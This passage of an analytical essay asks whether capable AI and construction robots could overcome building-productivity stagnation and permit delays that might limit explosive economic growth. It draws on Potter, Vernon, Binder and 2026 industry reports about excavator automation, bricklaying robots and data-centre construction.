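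In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that new ideas in their model improve all tasks, while real companies would have strong incentives to work on whichever tasks were bottlenecks. Coey also doubts that relationships estimated from past data will hold once AI does much of the research.

Construction counts against this objection, because building prices have risen faster than other prices for half a century, which is the kind of incentive Coey has in mind, and productivity hardly improved. But small builders with thin profit margins could never spend much on research, and cheap AI researchers would make that matter less. The record is therefore good evidence that high prices alone don't fix a bottleneck, but weaker evidence about what would happen if research became nearly free.

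### Growth that has to be built

Construction's share of GDP understates its importance if the rest of the economy needs new buildings to grow. A chip company can't keep doubling its output without more factories, and the factories need more power plants. Dourado's examples of blocked energy projects support this argument as much as they support the argument from precedent. Ramani and Wang also think it highly unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate without better ways of manipulating the physical world.

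As a rough calculation, suppose buildings and other structures wear out at 2% a year and their total stock grows by 2% a year, so builders add 4% of the stock annually. For the stock to grow by 30% a year, they would have to add 32%, or eight times as much. If productivity didn't improve, construction would need a workforce equal to about 40% of today's payroll jobs in the first year and about 90% after three more years of 30% growth.

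People couldn't keep that up for long, even if every office worker were retrained. By this calculation, flat productivity is a serious obstacle to explosive growth unless robots supply the labour or the economy can grow without a matching increase in structures.

In the online forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer argues that the economy could grow with less building. As people get richer, they spend more on things that are valuable for their weight, such as semiconductors and medical devices, and they probably don't want many houses each. Much of the cost of an MRI machine comes from the skilled labour needed to design and make complicated equipment in small numbers. If AI made skilled labour very cheap, companies could produce far more of this equipment without a similar increase in raw materials or floor space.

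This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an economy ten times as rich would have ten times as many houses. It is less convincing about what people need to produce goods, such as semiconductor factories, which are among the most expensive in the world. The post's own picture of a richer economy also includes "increasingly elaborate hospitals", which would require construction.

Forecasts of the fastest growth depend on more building. In Binder's calculation, a rapidly growing economy produces mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and consumer goods and services make up a much smaller share of output than they do today. Such an economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output. A forecaster who expects growth this fast therefore can't rely on people spending their money on things that need few buildings.

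Binder also replies that workers freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder told Forethought that people in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A factory that will be obsolete in five years doesn't have to last for fifty, and a simpler building may need less labour. Permits are less of a problem if companies can build elsewhere, and Binder expects investment to move to whichever states or countries allow it.

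The shortage of builders would matter most at the start, before there were many robots. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, growing roughly 19% a year, and then double again in another two. For comparison, China's electricity production grew about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007.

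## Would capable AI and robots remove the obstacles?

Potter thinks capable AI and robots could remove many of the obstacles. In an April 2026 interview with Jim O’Shaughnessy, *How to Fix America’s Building Problem*, he said that builders could finally fix their productivity problem with "sufficiently good AI, sufficiently good robot control". But past inventions make him cautious. He noted in 2025 that construction costs kept rising even though builders replaced plaster with drywall and adopted power tools, wood trusses and prefabricated windows. Without these inventions, costs might have risen faster.

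One likely reason earlier tools did so little to raise productivity is that each sped up only a few tasks. If hanging drywall takes 5% of the labour on a house, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the hours. The effect of AI on construction therefore depends largely on whether it produces a robot that can do most of the work on a site or just more single-purpose tools.

### Machines that can adjust

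Inventors have tried for over a century to automate bricklaying, which seems suited to machines because a mason sets thousands of nearly identical bricks in the same way. Potter's *Where are the robotic bricklayers*, an essay from the early 2020s, traces their patents back to 1899 and attributes much of their failure to mortar. Mortar changes thickness as it moves and varies from batch to batch, so a mason keeps checking whether each brick is level and making small corrections. A bricklaying machine has to supply both the force and the aim, whereas a nail gun leaves the aiming to a person.

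The most successful bricklaying robot Potter found is SAM (semi-automated mason), which contractors have used since 2015. It lays bricks up to about five times as fast as a person on long walls, but struggles to beat people on short ones. It can't turn corners or finish the joints, so masons have to follow it, and a technician has to stay on site. If laying bricks takes 60% of a crew's time, making that part five times as fast doesn't quite double the crew's overall speed.

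SAM also had trouble with changes that a mason would barely notice. On one project the masons switched to a different size of brick, and the operators had to remake the robot's digital map of where each brick went. On another, SAM's platform was too heavy for an unbraced wall, which delayed the whole job.

Better AI could fix the first problem, but not the second. It could also weaken one of Potter's main explanations for stagnation. Older machines repeated fixed motions, so they worked best in factories, where every item was the same. A robot that adapts to each site wouldn't need identical houses. Its maker could spread the cost of developing its software over every robot sold, even if each buyer built only five houses a year.

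Robots are not yet capable enough to remove the obstacles. Potter thinks AI is much worse at controlling robots than at answering questions, although it is improving. Scientific American points out that building sites vary far more than highways, and that car companies needed huge amounts of driving data to reach even today's level of automated driving.

Robots also may not work best by building the way people do. Potter said in an older interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that bricks and lumber have the size and weight they do because people have to lift them. He compared this to factories that gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned the whole building around the motors. A wall designed for robots to build might consist of insulated steel panels that lock together with little measuring. Such panels already exist, but they work less well for walls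 with windows.

A humanoid robot could avoid this redesign by using ordinary tools and materials. This would also have a legal advantage, because building codes already allow standard drywall, whereas a new kind of wall may need years of testing and approval.

### Drawings, codes and unions

AI is likely to help with design sooner than with physical work. Potter expects it to automate many design and engineering tasks, which could make new building methods less risky. Builders now rely on sparse drawings and unwritten habits partly because detailed drawings are expensive. If a new wall system requires $200,000 of design work, a small firm that builds 20 houses would pay $10,000 per house. If AI cut the total design cost to $10,000, the firm would pay $500 per house and might be willing to try the system.

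AI could also reduce paperwork. *New Zealand’s next AI frontier is on the job site* (2026), from the building research organisation BRANZ, suggests using AI for routine work such as incident reports. This would give skilled workers more time for building, but at most the time they now spend on paperwork.

Potter told O'Shaughnessy that varied sites and small scale held back factory-built housing, and that cleverer design wouldn't have solved these problems. By his rough figures, Swedish factories build 80–90% of the country's single-family homes, yet those homes seem to cost more than American ones. Climate and wages may explain some of the difference, but Sweden's experience still suggests that wider adoption of factory building wouldn't be enough to make homes cheaper.

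AI wouldn't make house modules easier to transport, but if robots could work cheaply on site, builders would have less reason to make modules.

New materials would still face delays. Architects and engineers usually won't specify a new building system until a major laboratory has tested it. Organisations that write model codes typically update them only every three or five years. An AI could write a code proposal in an afternoon, but the proposal would still have to wait for the committee to meet.

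Some workers would also resist. Potter cites the American elevator installers' union, which opposes prefabrication. When SAM appeared at a trade show in 2015, some masons feared for their jobs, according to Fortune (2019). The bricklayers' union was friendlier to MULE, the same company's mechanical arm, which lifts heavy blocks but leaves the mason in charge. Unions may therefore accept machines that make the work easier long before they accept ones that replace workers, even though replacing workers would raise labour productivity more.

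### Robots on building sites in 2026

For years, the most successful construction robots were small machines that did one repetitive task. Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that this is beginning to change. One of the small machines, a layout robot, draws the positions of walls on a concrete floor. This is useful because crews often put walls in the wrong place and have to move them later. In Autodesk's *Digital Builder Ep 138*, Tessa Lau, the head of Dusty Robotics, discusses how layout robots can help different trades coordinate earlier and work at the same time. Lau's company sells these robots, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

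Larger machines are now arriving. Bedrock Robotics adds equipment to ordinary excavators so that they can dig without an operator. The company said the excavators were working on infrastructure projects for firms including Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). Digging is a sensible place to start because one machine does most of the job and doesn't have to fit materials precisely, as it would around a window.

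Investors expect much more. Thibault's *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding* (2026) puts Bedrock's value at $4.1 billion. Thibault's *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M* (2026) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment firm, backed Gravis, a Swiss competitor, in a $200 million deal. SoftBank also supplied much of Katerra's money, so its support is weak evidence that a building technology will pay off. Even *Beyond the Hype* (2026), from Foundamental, a firm that invests in construction technology, acknowledges a gap that is still large between what companies have demonstrated and what they have proved.

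Humanoid robots are further behind. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* presents general-purpose robots as a logical next step after machines for bricklaying and concrete. But Construction Dive, summarising McKinsey's research, says that current humanoids mostly do repetitive tasks in predictable places, such as grocery aisles that have already been mapped. A half-built house is less predictable because it changes every day.

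So far, robots haven't visibly improved productivity industry-wide. Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Dec 2026*, finds that US construction spending has been roughly level since January 2024 while prices have risen 4–5% a year. At 4.5% inflation, the same spending buys about 8% less building after two years. Employment was flat or rising, so Zarenski concludes that productivity is falling. This doesn't tell us much about what robots can do, because few sites use them. The estimate also depends on the same imperfect price indexes as the longer record.

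### How much cheaper could a house get?

A robot can save labour without saving money. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Potter warned that it takes a lot of expensive equipment to replace what two or three workers can do in a day. Suppose three workers cost $400 each a day, or $1,200 in total, and one operator paid $400 can do the same job with a machine that costs $1,500 a day. Output per hour of labour triples, but total factor productivity falls because the same job now costs $1,900.

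Printing houses has a similar problem. By Potter's estimate, the walls that a 3D printer can make account for less than 10% of a building's value, and a crew can put up ordinary walls cheaply.

A construction robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how much it is used. Fortune reported that one company's construction robots cost between $75,000 and $500,000. Before repairs and electricity, a $200,000 robot used for five years costs $80 an hour if it works 500 hours a year, and $8 an hour if it works 5,000. A robot that only lays bricks sits idle while the plumbers are working, but one that can switch trades could keep working.

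Even free construction labour would cut the price of a new American single-family home by only about 30%. Construction accounts for about 60% of the price, and labour is about half of that. The table applies these shares to a $500,000 house.

| | Today | Free labour | Free labour, materials at half price | Free labour, everything else at half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labour | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
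| Materials | $150,000 | $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Land, financing, fees, profit and other costs | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Price | $500,000 | $350,000 | $275,000 | $175,000 |
| Fall in price | | 30% | 45% | 65% |

Materials could become cheaper if robots also worked in mines, factories and trucks. But bulk materials are already cheap, so a large fall in their price would probably require much cheaper energy and raw materials too.

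Land is a harder obstacle to remove, because robots can't make more of it near a popular city. They could help builders put more homes on each plot, but only if local rules allowed it. Where the rules fix the number of homes, cheaper construction may not help buyers much. People would still compete for the same number of homes, and developers who expected to spend less on building could offer more for the land. Approvals therefore affect who gets the savings as well as how long a project takes.

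The 30% limit applies to prices, not labour productivity. If robots did nearly all the work, output per hour of human labour could rise a hundredfold while the price of the house fell by less than a third. For growth forecasts, the number of buildings robots could put up matters more than the price of one house. That number would also depend on cheap materials and available land.

### A house in a day

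*Rapid Construction Techniques* (Vernon, 2023) describes how quickly humanoid robots might build houses if they worked well. A modern house takes between 1,500 and 5,000 hours of labour. One hundred robots working around the clock, each as fast as a person, would finish a house that needs 2,100 hours of labour in 21 hours. The largest houses would take about two days.

Most of the time savings would come from less waiting. Houses under construction are empty at night and at weekends, and often during the day while the builder waits for the next subcontractor. Vernon's robots would switch from carpentry to plumbing by running a different program. They would also do many steps in sequence, so a robot could cut each board to fit the slightly crooked one before it. To avoid running out of supplies, the builder would park trailers on site with enough materials for one and a half houses.

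Capable AI and robots would deal with several organisational obstacles at once. Vernon thinks the general contractor, who now spends most of the day coordinating other firms, would become a "robot wrangler". With wages 80% lower, houses would cost about 25% less. The builder would also save on interest, though not much on an ordinary house, where a loan that averages $150,000 over seven months at 8% costs $7,000 in interest. Nuclear plants would benefit far more, since interest can be half of their upfront cost when construction takes over ten years.

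Vernon admits that inspections couldn't continue in their current form, because a hundred robots could be left waiting days for an inspector. But if each house took a day to build, the number of active sites would fall by a factor of about 200. Vernon suggests assigning an inspector to each crew, or having a small team at City Hall watch video from the robots. Customers who change their minds would also cause delays.

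The proposal depends on robots that didn't exist in 2023 and still aren't doing this work. Vernon uses Tesla's target price of $20,000 per robot and acknowledges that the robots might turn out like early self-driving cars, impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in daily use. Mistakes would be less dangerous than on a road, since a robot that cuts a board in the wrong place can usually cut another. Leaks inside a wall are worse, because they may go unnoticed until the robots have built hundreds of houses the same way.

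Faster construction would also make permit approval most of the wait. If approval takes six months and construction takes seven, building the house in a day only cuts the total from thirteen months to about six.

### Data centres as a test of fast building

People can already build a house in less than a day. Vernon describes a competition in the early 1980s in which crews finished a standard house in under three hours. Professionals spent months planning it, and many workers stood around waiting to do their few minutes of work. Seven hundred people working for three hours use 2,100 hours of labour, the same as a small crew over several months. The organisers achieved this speed through extra planning and by keeping idle workers on hand, so productivity probably fell.

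Potter told O'Shaughnessy that he was surprised by how quickly companies had built data centres, and that the money and resources involved were comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He had expected local opposition to block anything so large. This is an informed impression and he gave no construction times for particular projects, but it counts against the idea that Americans can no longer build quickly.

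The data-centre boom doesn't show that construction workers have become more productive, because a company that expects large profits from a data centre can pay for overtime, extra crews and priority deliveries. On Zarenski's figures, overall US construction spending stayed level during the boom, so spending on other kinds of building must have been flat or falling. Much of the money for data centres also goes to chips rather than construction.

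Electricity is now limiting the data-centre boom. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects companies won't build all of them.

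Doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year, half the rate that defines explosive growth. The comparison is rough, because better chips do more computing with the same electricity. But data centres have to wait for transformers and power lines despite rich customers and extremely strong demand. Robots that could finish the building in a week wouldn't shorten that wait unless they also sped up equipment manufacturing and grid work.

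### Would fast growth change the rules?

Vernon expects fast construction to put pressure on slow governments. Waiting a few weeks for a permit seems reasonable when a house takes a year to build, but absurd when it takes a day. Builders with idle robots would complain constantly. Places would also compete for construction. In Vernon's example, a rural county on the Great Plains that welcomed it could rival Dubai within months.

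Potter's history of California suggests that growth can have the opposite effect. In the 1950s, Californians were proud of their growing state and looked forward to passing New York in population. By the 1960s, many had become rich enough to care more about polluted water and felled forests than about further growth, and they began electing politicians who restricted it. Potter also points out that the benefits of a new apartment building are spread across a city, while the traffic and noise affect the people next door. Those neighbours would have good reason to object even if robots made construction cheap.

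Data centres have followed both patterns. Local governments used to like them because they paid a lot of property tax without adding children to the schools or many cars to the roads. As the projects grew, people began to worry about power, water and AI itself, and opposition spread even in Virginia, which had long welcomed them. The boom shows that companies can build quickly where the rules allow, but also that local support can fade within a few years.

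Competition between places is more likely to work for factories and power plants than for houses. A company can put a robot factory in whichever county approves it first, but most people need a home near their job and family. Even so, places that allow housing can attract people. Potter attributes much of Austin's growth to how easy it is to build there, and thinks Miami's restrictions may have limited its growth.

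Governments can also change some rules without waiting for a boom. Several American jurisdictions now allow apartment buildings with a single staircase after campaigns by groups such as the Center for Building. The federal government has little direct control over local housing rules, but Potter thinks that by reducing environmental review it could do much more to speed up transmission lines, pipelines and large solar projects, which are the projects data centres need most.
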